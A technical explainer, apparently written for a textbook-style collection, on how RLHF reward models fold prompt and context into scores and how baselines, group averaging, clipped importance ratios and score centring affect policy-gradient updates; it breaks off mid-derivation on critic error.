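# Credit assignment when reward models score context the policy did not write

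## How a response is scored together with text the policy did not write

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, is trained to predict which answer they will choose. The reward model then scores the language model's new answers during training. Along with the answer, its input includes the question and, in longer exchanges, retrieved documents, tool output and the user's replies. The language model did not write this other text, but changes to it can raise or lower the score. In this setting, credit assignment means working out how much of a score the language model's own words account for.

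*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the basic RLHF procedure in three steps. Developers first fine-tune a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between responses and train a reward model on them. Finally, the language model writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores each one, and an optimizer adjusts the language model's parameters to raise the scores. RLHF is now one part of a longer process called post-training, which also includes reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

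We write x for a prompt and y for a response. The policy π(y|x) is the language model in training, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The reward model takes x and y and returns a single number, the reward r(x,y). Context is all the text in the reward model's input that the policy did not generate. In the simplest case the context is just the prompt, so x can stand for either.

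Lambert describes the usual reward model as a language model with a small linear layer on top. It takes the prompt and response as one sequence of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and the linear layer turns the model's internal representation at the last token into a single number, such as −3 or 5. The model has no separate output for the prompt's contribution to that number.

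### From a score to an update

The policy learns by trial. It samples a response, and the training algorithm makes that response more probable after a good score and less probable after a bad one. In policy-gradient methods, the family of algorithms that made RLHF popular, the change to the policy's parameters θ is proportional to

(r(x,y) − b) · ∇θ log π(y|x)

The second factor is the score function, the gradient of the log-probability of y with respect to the parameters. It points in the direction that makes y more probable. The name comes from statistics and is unrelated to the reward model's score. The number b is the baseline, which the algorithm subtracts from the reward before the update and which must not depend on the response being scored. The update raises the probability of y if the difference is positive and lowers it if the difference is negative, and a larger difference in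 either direction produces a larger update.

The simplest baselines, Lambert notes, are an average of the rewards in a batch or a moving average over time. A more informative choice is the policy's own average reward from the same starting point. The reward minus that average is the advantage:

A(x,y) = r(x,y) − E[r(x,y′)], with y′ drawn from π(·|x)

An advantage of +1 means the response scored one point above what the policy usually gets for that prompt. Subtracting a baseline that depends only on the prompt can make the updates less noisy without changing their expected value.

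RLHF usually adds a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model π_ref, which is normally a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. Training then maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and π_ref. The KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and β sets how strong the penalty is.

Text that the policy did not write can change the reward, but the update does not train the policy to produce it. Lambert's derivation of the update starts from the probability of a whole episode, which is the product of the probability of the opening prompt, the policy's probability for each of its actions, and the environment's probability for whatever comes back after each action. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the policy's terms depend on its parameters θ, so the gradient of everything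 else is zero. No term in the update adjusts the probability of a prompt or a tool output, and implementations apply a mask that keeps only the tokens the policy generated. But the reward that multiplies those terms covers the entire text. If a hostile prompt lowers the score, the lower reward is applied to the policy's tokens, because those are the only ones in the formula.

### Three kinds of uncontrolled text

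How serious this is depends on when the text arrives and on whether the policy had a hand in it.

Some text is fixed before the policy begins to write, such as a prompt from a dataset, system instructions, or documents that a search step has already fetched. In standard RLHF, all the text the policy did not write is of this kind. Lambert contrasts this with ordinary reinforcement learning, where each action changes the state that the learner faces next. In RLHF, the trainers draw prompts from a dataset, the policy's response does not determine the next prompt, and one prompt with one response makes a complete episode.

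That arrangement does not hold in longer tasks, where a coding agent issues a command and gets output back, or a chatbot answers and the user writes again. Some text z now arrives after the response y, and the reward model may score x, y and z together. If z has the same distribution whatever the policy did, so that p(z|x,y) = p(z|x), then z is exogenous, meaning the policy's actions did not cause it. Examples include a temperature reading from a weather service, a random network failure, and a notice that the training environment inserts on a fixed schedule. The policy may still have to react to such text.

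Other text comes after the response and depends on it, so p(z|x,y) changes with y. Examples are the output of a program the policy wrote, the search results for a query it chose, and a user's irritated reply to a curt answer. A low score caused by such text may be partly deserved. If the policy's response provoked an angry reply, removing the reply's whole effect on the score would also remove a reason for the policy to be polite.

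The same text can be a consequence of one response and fixed context for another. If a chatbot gives a wrong answer, the user complains, and the chatbot answers again, the complaint is a consequence of the first answer but fixed context for the second, just like a prompt. A single message can also contain both kinds of text. For example, a tool's output may include a figure that the policy asked for and a timestamp that it could not have influenced.

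### Comparisons leave the zero point free

Even with fixed prompts only, the scale on which a reward model scores responses is stranger than it looks. Most reward models learn from comparisons, in which a labeller picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns a pair of scores into a probability:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

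Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigns to the labeller's actual choice. With y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one, the loss is

L = −log σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻))

Now add to every reward an amount C(x) that depends on the prompt alone. The difference inside the loss becomes

[r(x,y⁺) + C(x)] − [r(x,y⁻) + C(x)] = r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻)

and L is unchanged. C can be any function at all. It could add 100 to every response to a prompt in French and take 7 from every response to a prompt about cooking. The loss would stay exactly the same, and so would the reward model's accuracy at picking the preferred response. Scores for different prompts therefore share no fixed zero. A reward of 3 on one prompt and −3 on another is no evidence that the first response is the better one, even if the reward model has learned the labellers' preferences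 perfectly.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt, and treat this ambiguity as well known. They also show that equivalent reward functions have the same optimal policy under the KL-penalised objective. The optimal probability of a response is π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β), divided by the sum of that expression over all responses. Adding a function of the prompt, C(x), to the reward multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by exp(C(x)/β), which cancels. The policy that training should reach is therefore unchanged, though a finite run on noisy samples may not reach it.

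Developers often normalise a reward model by shifting every score by the same amount, which cannot correct for constants that differ from prompt to prompt. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, notes that the reward model's loss is invariant to shifts in reward and adds a bias so that the labellers' demonstrations score 0 on average before reinforcement learning begins. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) describes the same step for a summarization model, using the average reward over the reference summaries to set the bias in the final layer.

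A per-prompt repair came from researchers who needed several reward models to be comparable with one another. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, wanted to combine an ensemble of reward models by taking, for instance, the median or the minimum of their scores. If each member has its own C(x), the minimum may simply come from whichever member has the lowest constant. They therefore added a penalty to the training objective, proportional to

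(r(x,y⁺) + r(x,y⁻))²

which pulls the sum of each pair's rewards towards zero. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) uses the same penalty in training a reward model for mathematical reasoning. Because the comparison loss is flat in the direction of C(x), even a small penalty is enough to select a value, and the value it favours puts zero halfway between the two training responses. That midpoint need not be the average score of what the policy writes later, and on prompts outside the training data nothing enforces it.

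Comparisons across prompts would also determine the constants. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory does not require both responses to answer the same prompt, and it argues that mixing prompts can improve annotation quality. For such a pair, the constants enter the loss as C(x₁) − C(x₂), which does not cancel. The drawback is that annotators have to judge, for example, whether a recipe answers its question better than a proof answers a different one.

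The scores that released reward models give vary a good deal from prompt to prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, estimated the share of score variation that lies between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. The share was 0.34 to 0.64 for six open reward models on HelpSteer2, a set of rated responses, and about zero for the human ratings on the same prompts.

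### Models trained on single texts

Sentiment and toxicity classifiers, which some experiments use as reward models, do not have this freedom because they are trained on single labelled texts. If a classifier gives score s to a text labelled "positive", the usual loss is −log σ(s), and adding C changes it to −log σ(s + C). The loss contains no second score that would cancel C, so the labels fix the zero point of the scale. Eisenstein and colleagues make the same point about reward models trained on "pointwise" annotations of toxicity or factuality, whose scores they combine without adjustment. Regression on human ratings has a similar effect because, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski show, its loss penalises any gap between the average score of a prompt's responses and their average rating.

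In practice, the penalty does not eliminate the gap. Three of the six reward models measured were trained on ratings of single responses, and their scores also varied between prompts far more than the human ratings did, so the free constant in the Bradley-Terry loss cannot fully explain why scores depend on the prompt.

A fixed zero does not remove the prompt's influence either. A text that opens with insults is more hostile than one that does not, and a classifier applied to the whole text should score it as more hostile. In experiments with classifier rewards, the policy often continues text that someone else started. In Hugging Face's *Tune GPT2 to generate positive reviews*, a small language model gets the start of a real film review and writes the rest, and the reward is the output of a sentiment classifier. A common implementation joins the opening and the continuation into one string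 and scores that. Rafailov and colleagues use a similar setup in their film-review experiment, with a classifier's probability that the text is positive given both the prompt x and the response y.

The prompt can strongly affect such a score. In the film-review task of *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025), the policy receives up to 64 tokens and writes up to 48, so the prompt may make up more than half of the finished text. The researchers also scored the prompts alone. One prompt, which called a film awful and its plot stupid, scored −2.99. A policy trained with ordinary RLHF continued it mostly favourably ("it's still a good movie") and got −1.50, which is easiest to explain if the classifier's input included the prompt. The cause of the low score is less clear in an example from their toxicity task. The prompt "YEC is a stupid, unthinking"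 scored −3.60 alone and −3.47 with the RLHF policy's continuation, but that continuation called its target hateful and racist, so the prompt does not fully account for the low score.

A fixed zero also does not show that a reward is good. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early RLHF paper, compared a policy trained on a review-sentiment classifier with policies trained on human preferences for positive and happy continuations. Labellers preferred the output of the model trained on human feedback in 77% of contexts.

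The level of a Bradley-Terry reward model's scores on a given prompt is partly an arbitrary result of training, while the level of a classifier's scores reflects a real property of the text. This difference matters less for credit assignment than one might expect, because the policy did not choose the prompt in either case.

### Prompt offset and context interaction

One decomposition covers both cases. Write the reward as

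r(x,y) = m(x) + A(x,y)

The prompt offset m(x) is the part of the reward that is the same for every response to x. This definition does not determine a unique value, because adding a constant to m(x) and subtracting it from the rest of the reward leaves the total unchanged. By convention, m(x) is the mean reward over the current policy's responses to x, which makes the rest of the reward exactly the advantage.

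Under this convention, the offset depends on both the reward model and the policy, so it shifts as the policy learns. Figures from Chaudhary and colleagues give an idea of how far. On film-review openings that scored −2.5 or lower, continuations by the small language model GPT-2 averaged −2.607 before fine-tuning, close to the scores of the openings. With the same prompts and classifier, the average rose to −1.161 after ordinary RLHF and to −0.44 after the researchers' own variant, which concentrates training on the worst-scoring episodes.

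A small example makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose the training data consist of two prompts, equally common. Prompt A is hostile and prompt B is polite. Under each of them the policy writes a good response half the time and a bad response half the time, and the reward model gives these scores:

| Prompt | Good response | Bad response | Prompt offset | Advantage (good, bad) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
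| A (hostile) | −3 | −5 | −4 | +1, −1 |
| B (polite) | 5 | 3 | +4 | +1, −1 |

Under both prompts, the good response scores 2 higher than the bad one. But a bad answer to the polite user scores 3 and a good answer to the hostile user scores −3, so sorting the four responses by reward puts both answers to the polite user on top. A single global bias does not correct this, because the four rewards already average zero. Comparisons within a prompt don't correct it either, because they depend only on the difference between the two rewards. The Bradley-Terry probability that a labeller prefers the good response is σ(2), about 0.88, for both prompts, and it would be the same if the rewards were +1 and −1 under each prompt.

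The example exaggerates how much of the variation is between prompts. The variance of the offsets is 16 and the variance within each prompt is 1, so about 94% of the variation is between prompts, well above the shares that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found in released reward models.

It also leaves something out. The hostile prompt lowers both scores by the same amount, and a context can do more than that. A context interaction is a change in the reward gap between two responses when the context changes. For responses y and y′ and contexts x and x′ it is

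[r(x,y) − r(x,y′)] − [r(x′,y) − r(x′,y′)]

Each bracket compares two responses in the same context, so the offset cancels. The example uses the same two responses under both prompts, so the result is 2 − 2 = 0.

Many interactions are what the task calls for. A joke should score higher than a sober answer when the user has asked for a joke, and lower when the user has just reported a death in the family. A reward model with no interactions would rank the same responses in the same order for every question, which would make it useless. Other interactions are mistakes, as when flattery earns extra reward only because the user claims to be a professor. The formula gives a nonzero number in both cases, and deciding whether it is warranted requires judging what the task calls for.

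## What a prompt offset does to a policy-gradient update

A policy-gradient update multiplies the score function by the whole reward, including the prompt offset m(x). The offset doesn't change the update on average, as long as the policy being trained wrote the responses.

### Why the offset averages out

Let s(x,y) stand for the score function ∇θ log π(y|x). For a given prompt, the expected update splits into two terms:

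E[r(x,y) · s(x,y)] = m(x) · E[s(x,y)] + E[A(x,y) · s(x,y)], with y drawn from π(·|x)

The offset comes out of the expectation because it is the same number for every response. It multiplies the average of the score function, which is zero:

Σ_y π(y|x) ∇θ log π(y|x) = Σ_y ∇θ π(y|x) = ∇θ Σ_y π(y|x) = ∇θ 1 = 0

The first step holds because the gradient of log π is the gradient of π divided by π, and the last because probabilities sum to 1 for any parameters. Making one response more probable makes others less probable by the same total, so a reward that is equal for all responses adds nothing to the expected gradient.

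The argument applies to each prompt separately, so it holds even though a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt. It also holds when m(x) changes as the policy learns, because the update treats its current value as a constant when differentiating. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) gives the general condition that a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged if, given the prompt, it is independent of the response it applies to. The baseline can be random, and it can depend on other responses to the same prompt.

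The KL-penalised objective has the same indifference to offsets, as the exponential formula for its optimal policy π* showed. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, use an equivalent identity that will be needed again below. For every response y that the reference model can produce,

r(x,y) − β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] = V(x)

Here V(x) is the highest average KL-penalised reward that any policy can get on prompt x. Adding C(x) to the reward raises V(x) by the same amount. In the example with the hostile prompt A and the polite prompt B, if β is 1 and the reference model gives good and bad answers equally often, the optimal policy gives the good answer 88% of the time under both prompts. V is about −3.57 for A and 4.43 for B, a difference of 8, which is also the difference between the offsets.

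An older result covers episodes with many steps. Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, had in mind problems such as running a mobile phone network. The reward there is minus the number of customers with poor bandwidth, and it depends heavily on how many customers turn up, which in turn depends on things like news events and traffic accidents. They split the state into an exogenous part u and a remainder e, and require two things of an action a:

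P(u′,e′ | u,e,a) = P(u′|u) · P(e′ | u,e,a)

r = r_exo(u) + r_end(u,e,a)

The first condition is that how u evolves does not depend on the action or on e. The second is that the reward is the sum of an exogenous term, which depends only on u, and r_end. The value of a state then splits into two matching parts, and the exogenous part is the same for every policy. Any policy that is optimal for r_end alone is therefore optimal for the full problem.

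Single-turn RLHF satisfies both conditions, with the prompt as u and m(x) as the exogenous reward. Context interactions are allowed because r_end can also depend on u. But in a conversation, the user's replies usually break the first condition.

### The noise it adds

Training works from samples, and the offset does not cancel in a single sample. To see this in the example, give the policy one adjustable number per prompt, a logit θ, so that the probability of the good answer is σ(θ). The score function is then 1 minus that probability for the good answer, and minus that probability for the bad one. With both answers equally likely, a single sample on prompt A gives one of two gradients:

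| Answer sampled on A | Score function | Reward | Gradient | Gradient after subtracting −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | +0.5 | −3 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| Bad | −0.5 | −5 | +2.5 | +0.5 |
| Mean (variance) | 0 | −4 | +0.5 (4) | +0.5 (0) |

A positive gradient raises the logit and makes the good answer more likely. The average gradient is correct with or without the baseline. But without the baseline, sampling the good answer makes it less likely, and with a step size of 0.1 its probability falls from 0.50 to 0.46. On prompt B the signs are reversed. A good answer gives a gradient of +2.5 and a bad one gives −1.5, so a bad answer to the polite user becomes more likely whenever the policy samples it.

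Larger batches reduce the noise slowly. With four independent samples on A, the averaged update still points the wrong way 31% of the time, and with sixteen, it does so about 11% of the time. A baseline averaged over a large mixed batch would not help, because it would be about zero here.

More generally, the offset adds

m² · E[‖s‖²] + 2m · E[A‖s‖²]

to the variance of a single-sample gradient. The first term grows with the square of the offset, so an offset ten times as large adds about a hundred times as much variance. The second term can be negative, which is why subtracting the mean reward is not always the way to get the lowest variance. The baseline that does is E[r‖s‖²] / E[‖s‖²], an average that gives more weight to responses with large gradients. Han and Hu expect it to lie above the mean reward in language models, since longer responses have larger gradients and tend to score higher.

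Dietterich and colleagues worked out when removing an exogenous reward reduces the number of trial episodes needed to estimate a policy's average return. Their bound on that number falls exactly when

Var(exogenous return) > −2 · Cov(exogenous return, remaining return)

An offset defined as the policy's mean reward for each prompt passes the test whenever it varies between prompts, because the remaining reward averages zero under every prompt and so has zero covariance with the offset. In the example, removing the offset cuts the variance of the reward across both prompts from 17 to 1. To estimate the average reward to within 0.5 with 95% confidence, the bound requires 1,360 episodes before the offset is removed and 80 after. A poor estimate of the offset can fail the test, however. Subtracting −12 and +12 instead of −4 and +4 would raise the variance to 65.

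### Noise that changes where training ends up

Noise of this kind can do more than slow learning, because the policy generates its own training data and an unlucky update changes what it samples next. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, tried to separate this effect from variance. The variance of the gradient is a quadratic function of the baseline, so two baselines equally far above and below the minimum-variance one give the same variance. The paper compares such pairs on bandits, which are problems with a single state and a handful of actions, or arms.

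On a bandit with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, all fifteen runs with the higher baseline found the best arm, while some runs with the lower baseline settled on the second-best. This happens because a low baseline makes the reward minus the baseline positive for almost any action, so the update reinforces whatever the policy just did and the policy repeats it. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. A high baseline makes the policy back away from recent choices, which is slower but makes it less likely to get stuck.

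An unsubtracted prompt offset acts like a badly chosen baseline. In the running example, every answer to B has a positive reward, so each update on B makes the sampled answer more likely, while every answer to A has a negative reward, so each update on A makes the sampled answer less likely. The expected first step is the same for both prompts, but later steps can differ.

The strongest results concern natural policy gradient, which rescales each update according to how much it changes the policy's probabilities. On a bandit, this means dividing by the probability of the sampled action. With arms worth 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1 (the same as rewards of 2 and 1 with no baseline), between 5% and 22% of runs ended on the worse arm, depending on the step size. Chung and colleagues also constructed a three-armed bandit on which the minimum-variance baseline can lead to the wrong arm, while a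 baseline with higher variance reaches the right one with probability 1.

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei et al., 2023) explains why the policy's own average reward works well as a baseline in this setting. Without a baseline, an unlucky run of samples of one inferior action drives the probability of all the others down exponentially, fast enough that there is a real chance the policy never tries another action. With the average reward as the baseline, the update shrinks as the policy commits to an action, because the average approaches that action's reward. The probability of the alternatives then falls no faster than 1/t after t steps, so the policy is certain to sample them again eventually. The paper proves that the policy converges to the best action with probability 1, even though the variance is unbounded with or without the baseline. Finding the best action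 can still take a long time. In one simulation with very noisy rewards, a policy that started on an arm worth 0.95 took about eight million steps to find the one worth 0.97.

It is unclear how much of this applies to language models. The proofs assume a separate parameter for every action and exact knowledge of the average reward, and the failures depend on dividing by the action's probability. For the ordinary policy gradient, Chung and colleagues proved convergence to the better of two arms, though in their experiments a negative baseline could still leave the policy stuck near the worse one. They saw similar behaviour in a small grid world with several rooms, where a low enough baseline left the agent unable to reach any goal, but that test also used natural gradients. RLHF's KL penalty should make premature commitment less likely, since it discourages the policy from putting all its probability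 on one answer. But RLHF runs are short, and a guarantee of eventual recovery helps little if training stops after a few hundred steps.

Experiments on language models show that the level of the baseline can matter a great deal. In *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, Marek and Ryabinin (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on Countdown, a number puzzle, and slightly perturbed the weights of the copy that generated the answers. Training was least stable with rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and most stable after subtracting the average reward for each puzzle. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) reports a different failure, which occurred when a model was trained on responses from a distribution concentrated on bad outputs, with the average reward of those responses as the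 baseline. The update reinforced responses that were bad but not the worst, and the model quickly learned to write them, though a higher baseline helped.

Neither experiment is a clean test of committal behaviour, because both used responses from a different distribution than the policy being trained, so the zero-mean proof does not apply.

### Clipped ratios turn the offset into a bias

Large training systems usually generate responses with one piece of software and compute gradients with another. The two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same text even with identical parameters, and the generating copy is often a few updates out of date. Call its distribution μ(y|x). The standard remedy is to multiply each sample's gradient by the importance ratio w = π(y|x)/μ(y|x), which restores the proof:

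E_μ[w · s] = Σ_y μ(y|x) · [π(y|x)/μ(y|x)] · s(x,y) = Σ_y π(y|x) · s(x,y) = 0

For a long response, w is a product of hundreds or thousands of token ratios. Han and Hu note that it can span several orders of magnitude, so that a few samples dominate the batch. Implementations therefore limit w, for instance by clipping it to a fixed range. This replaces w with a function f(w), and the average of f(w) · s is generally no longer zero. Because the offset multiplies that average, it now shifts the expected update.

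Suppose that the sampler still gives the good answer with probability 0.5, while the policy in training has reached 0.8. The score function is now 0.2 for the good answer and −0.8 for the bad one. The ratios are 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and clipping to the range 0.8 to 1.2 turns them into 1.2 and 0.8. The weighted scores are 1.2 × 0.2 = 0.24 and 0.8 × (−0.8) = −0.64, and their average under the sampler is

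0.5 × 0.24 + 0.5 × (−0.64) = −0.20

If the rewards were +1 and −1, the expected update would be 0.5 × 0.24 + 0.5 × 0.64 = +0.44, which correctly favours the good answer. Prompt B adds 4 to both rewards, which changes the update by 4 × (−0.20) = −0.80, to −0.36. Training now makes the good answer to B less likely, and more samples will not help, because −0.36 is the expected update. Any offset above 2.2 would reverse the update's direction.

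The size of the problem depends on how the ratio is limited:

| Weight on each sample | Average weighted score | Update from rewards of +1 and −1 | Expected update on A | Expected update on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact ratio | 0 | +0.32 | +0.32 | +0.32 |
| Ratio capped at 1.2 | −0.04 | +0.28 | +0.44 | +0.12 |
| Ratio clipped to 0.8–1.2 | −0.20 | +0.44 | +1.24 | −0.36 |
| No ratio | −0.30 | +0.50 | +1.70 | −0.70 |

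In every row but the first, the positive offset on B pulls the policy back towards the sampler's 50%, and the negative offset on A pushes it further away. PPO, the algorithm used in much early RLHF, clips somewhat differently. It takes the smaller of a clipped and an unclipped objective, and a sample contributes no gradient when the clipped one is smaller. PPO does no better in this example. With rewards of +1 and −1, neither sample contributes and the update is zero. With B's raw rewards, only the bad answer still contributes, and the expected update is −0.48.

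Han and Hu's solution is to change the quantity that training estimates. In place of the average of reward times weighted score, they use the covariance of the two under the sampler:

Cov_μ(r, f(w)·s) = E_μ[r · f(w) · s] − E_μ[r] · E_μ[f(w) · s]

Adding a constant to the reward does not change a covariance. The covariance is −0.36 − 4 × (−0.20) = +0.44 for prompt B, and it is the same for prompt A. It equals the ordinary policy gradient when the ratio is exact or when the sampler and policy agree. Otherwise, clipping still distorts it somewhat (here it is 0.44 instead of the exact 0.32), but the offset no longer contributes to the distortion.

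Computing a covariance requires centring only one of the two variables. When a single ratio applies to the whole response, it is therefore enough to take a group of responses to the same prompt and subtract their average reward from each reward. The centred rewards sum to zero, so any constant shared by the weighted scores, including their nonzero average, drops out.

Some methods use no ratio and rely on the KL penalty instead. Cao and colleagues show why this can work. By the identity above, the reward minus the KL term equals V(x) for every response at the optimal policy. If the baseline is also V(x), every update at that policy is zero, regardless of where the responses came from. The group's average KL-penalised reward meets this requirement, but the developer can no longer choose the baseline freely, because lowering it by δ adds δ times the gradient for imitating the sampler's responses.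 *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about imitating an older version of the policy.

Some developers lower the baseline on purpose. Arnal et al., in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, prove that training on another policy's responses improves the policy when the baseline is no higher than the expected reward. Cao and colleagues show that a small constant shift can protect against overrating responses that are rare in the data. A leftover prompt offset is a much cruder version of this shift because it can differ on every prompt, and where it is negative it pushes the policy away from the sampler.

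The argument from the KL penalty also assumes that nothing random happens between the policy's tokens. Cao and colleagues note that if the episode contains unpredictable tool output or user replies, the identity holds only on average, and the optimal policy is in general no longer a fixed point of training.

### Ratios for single tokens

To avoid the huge products, many systems apply a separate ratio to each token. This corrects for the choice of each token but not for the distribution of the text before it, so even with exact ratios, the update estimates the gradient of an approximate objective. Clipped token ratios also bring back the bias that the group average removed.

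The context for a single token is all the text before it, including the policy's own earlier words. Each such prefix has its own average weighted score and its own expected reward, which acts like an offset for the next token. Subtracting one group average from the final reward removes the prompt's offset but not the prefixes' offsets.

A two-token response shows this. Suppose the first token is "yes" or "no" with equal probability and alone determines the reward, which is +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no" after subtracting the average. After "yes", the sampler picks a certain second token with probability 0.5 and the policy with 0.8, as in the clipped example, so the weighted score averages −0.20. The expected update to that token's logit is 0.5 × (+1) × (−0.20) = −0.10, but it should be zero because the second token doesn't affect the reward. With the same mismatch after "no", the update there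 would be +0.10. The policy therefore moves towards the sampler after "yes" and away from it after "no".

Han and Hu give the general form of this error. With clipped token ratios and a group-average baseline, the expected update is the desired one plus

Cov_μ(r, Σ_t s̄(h_t))

where h_t is the prefix before token t and s̄(h_t) is the average weighted score at that prefix. The sum differs from one response to another because they pass through different prefixes, so centring the rewards does not remove it.

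Score centring, which Marek and Ryabinin introduced, subtracts s̄(h_t) from the weighted score of each token. s̄(h_t) can be computed because it is a sum over the possible next tokens, whereas the corresponding average for whole responses would require a sum over every possible response. Marek and Ryabinin store the sampler's probabilities for its 128 most likely tokens and use the policy being trained to approximate the rest. Their run times were within 1% of those of the alternatives.

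The paper calls this error *drift*, a pull towards the sampler that contains no information about which tokens earned the reward. The error can compound because the sampler is an imperfect copy of the policy and each policy update is copied back into it, whereas imitating a fixed model is usually harmless. To test this, a model with 30 billion parameters was trained on mathematics problems while the sampler's numbers were stored at lower and lower precision. With the mildest reduction in precision, training without any correction was stable and reached 58% accuracy. With the harshest, score centring reached 30% and importance ratios capped from above reached 12%, while every other method ended below 5%. Centring was not always enough by itself. On a smaller model whose sampler was updated only every 64 steps, it worked best combined with capped or masked ratios, because centring alone still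 measures the covariance under the sampler's distribution.

These severe conditions, with short responses, were chosen to stand in for long training runs with milder mismatch. All the methods also subtracted the group's average reward, which already removed the prompt offset, so centring removed only the error at later prefixes.

Centring the score works with any constant baseline and a single sample, so it can remove the prompt offset's bias even without a group, but it does not remove the noise. In the clipped example, the centred scores are +0.44 and −0.44. With B's raw rewards of 5 and 3, the two possible gradients are +2.20 and −1.32, which average to the correct 0.44 but have a variance of about 3.1. Subtracting 4 from the rewards makes both gradients 0.44.

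## Baselines computed separately for each prompt

The obvious remedy for a prompt offset is to estimate it separately for each prompt and subtract it. A good estimate removes the noise that the offset adds and most of the bias from clipped ratios. In the example with the hostile prompt A and the polite prompt B, the batch average is zero, so subtracting it has no effect, but subtracting each prompt's own average (−4 for A and +4 for B) removes both offsets.

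In a real run, nobody knows those two numbers, and they change as the policy learns. Algorithms differ in how they estimate them, what resources the estimates require, and how the estimates can be wrong.

### Averaging responses to the same prompt

RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out, samples k responses to a prompt and scores them all. The baseline for each response is the average reward of the others:

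b_i = 1/(k−1) · Σ_{j≠i} r(x,y_j)

The baseline for each response excludes that response's own reward, because a baseline must not depend on the response it applies to. If each response's baseline were its own reward, every difference between reward and baseline would be zero and the policy would learn nothing.

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and later used for its reasoning model R1, breaks this rule. It subtracts the average r̄ of the whole group of G responses, including the scored one. The damage turns out to be slight. The group average consists of the response's own reward with weight 1/G and the leave-one-out average with weight (G−1)/G, so

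r_i − r̄ = r_i − (1/G)·r_i − ((G−1)/G)·b_i = ((G−1)/G) · (r_i − b_i)

Every centred reward is therefore its leave-one-out version multiplied by the same factor, which is 1/2 for a group of two and 7/8 for a group of eight. The expected update points in the right direction but is a little too small, which a slightly higher learning rate can fix. *SocialRL* (2026) gives a related result for conversations with several turns, where the rewards are also divided by their standard deviation. Apart from a change of overall scale, the error in that case shrinks in proportion to 1/G.

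When two responses are sampled for prompt A, half of all pairs contain two good or two bad answers. Both advantages are then zero, so the pair contributes no gradient. In the other half, leave-one-out gives the good answer an advantage of +2 and the bad one −2, and each produces a gradient of +1 in favour of the good answer. The average over all pairs is the correct +0.5, with a variance of 0.25, compared with a variance of 2 for the average of two samples without a baseline. The leave-one-out numbers are the same on prompt B because the offset cancels.

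Computing a separate baseline for each prompt requires k generations and k scores per prompt, so a fixed number of responses covers fewer prompts. If all the rewards in a group are equal, that computation is wasted. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so the method doesn't identify which part of a long answer earned the reward.

The mean reward also differs slightly from the minimum-variance baseline, which gives more weight to responses with large gradients. When good and bad answers are equally likely, their gradients are the same size and the two baselines are equal. Once the policy gives the good answer 80% of the time, the mean reward on prompt A is −3.4 and the minimum-variance baseline is −4.6. The variance of a single-sample gradient is then 3.39 with no baseline, 0.23 with the mean and 0 with the minimum-variance baseline. The mean removes 93% of the variance, and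 removing the rest requires the size of each response's gradient, which ordinary training does not compute separately.

### The reward of the greedy response

ReMax needs only one extra response per prompt, the greedy response ŷ, which takes the most probable token at every step. It subtracts the reward of this response, r(x,ŷ), from the reward of the sampled response. This satisfies the rule because ŷ depends on the prompt and the policy's current parameters but not on the sample. ReMax has to generate and score ŷ, but uses it only to compute the baseline.

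However, a single response's reward can be far from the average. Suppose the greedy response ŷ in the example is good. Under both prompts, good answers then get an advantage of 0 and bad answers get −2. The offset cancels because the reward model scored ŷ under the same prompt, but the baseline is one point above the mean, and the policy learns only from its bad answers.

### A learned value function

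PPO estimates the average with a second network, called the value function or critic. At each position t in the response, the critic takes the text so far, s_t, as input and predicts the reward still to come, V(s_t). It learns by minimising the squared difference between V(s_t) and a target computed from the rewards that followed (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026, *To Critic Or Not To Critic*).

A critic needs only one response per prompt and provides a separate baseline for every token. It can also use information that the policy lacks, such as a reference solution, provided that this information is independent of the next token given the text so far. But developers have to store and train another network, and its predictions have to be good.

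Suppose that the critic's prediction for a prompt is off by e(x), so that V(x) = m(x) + e(x). Then

r(x,y) − V(x) = A(x,y) − e(x)

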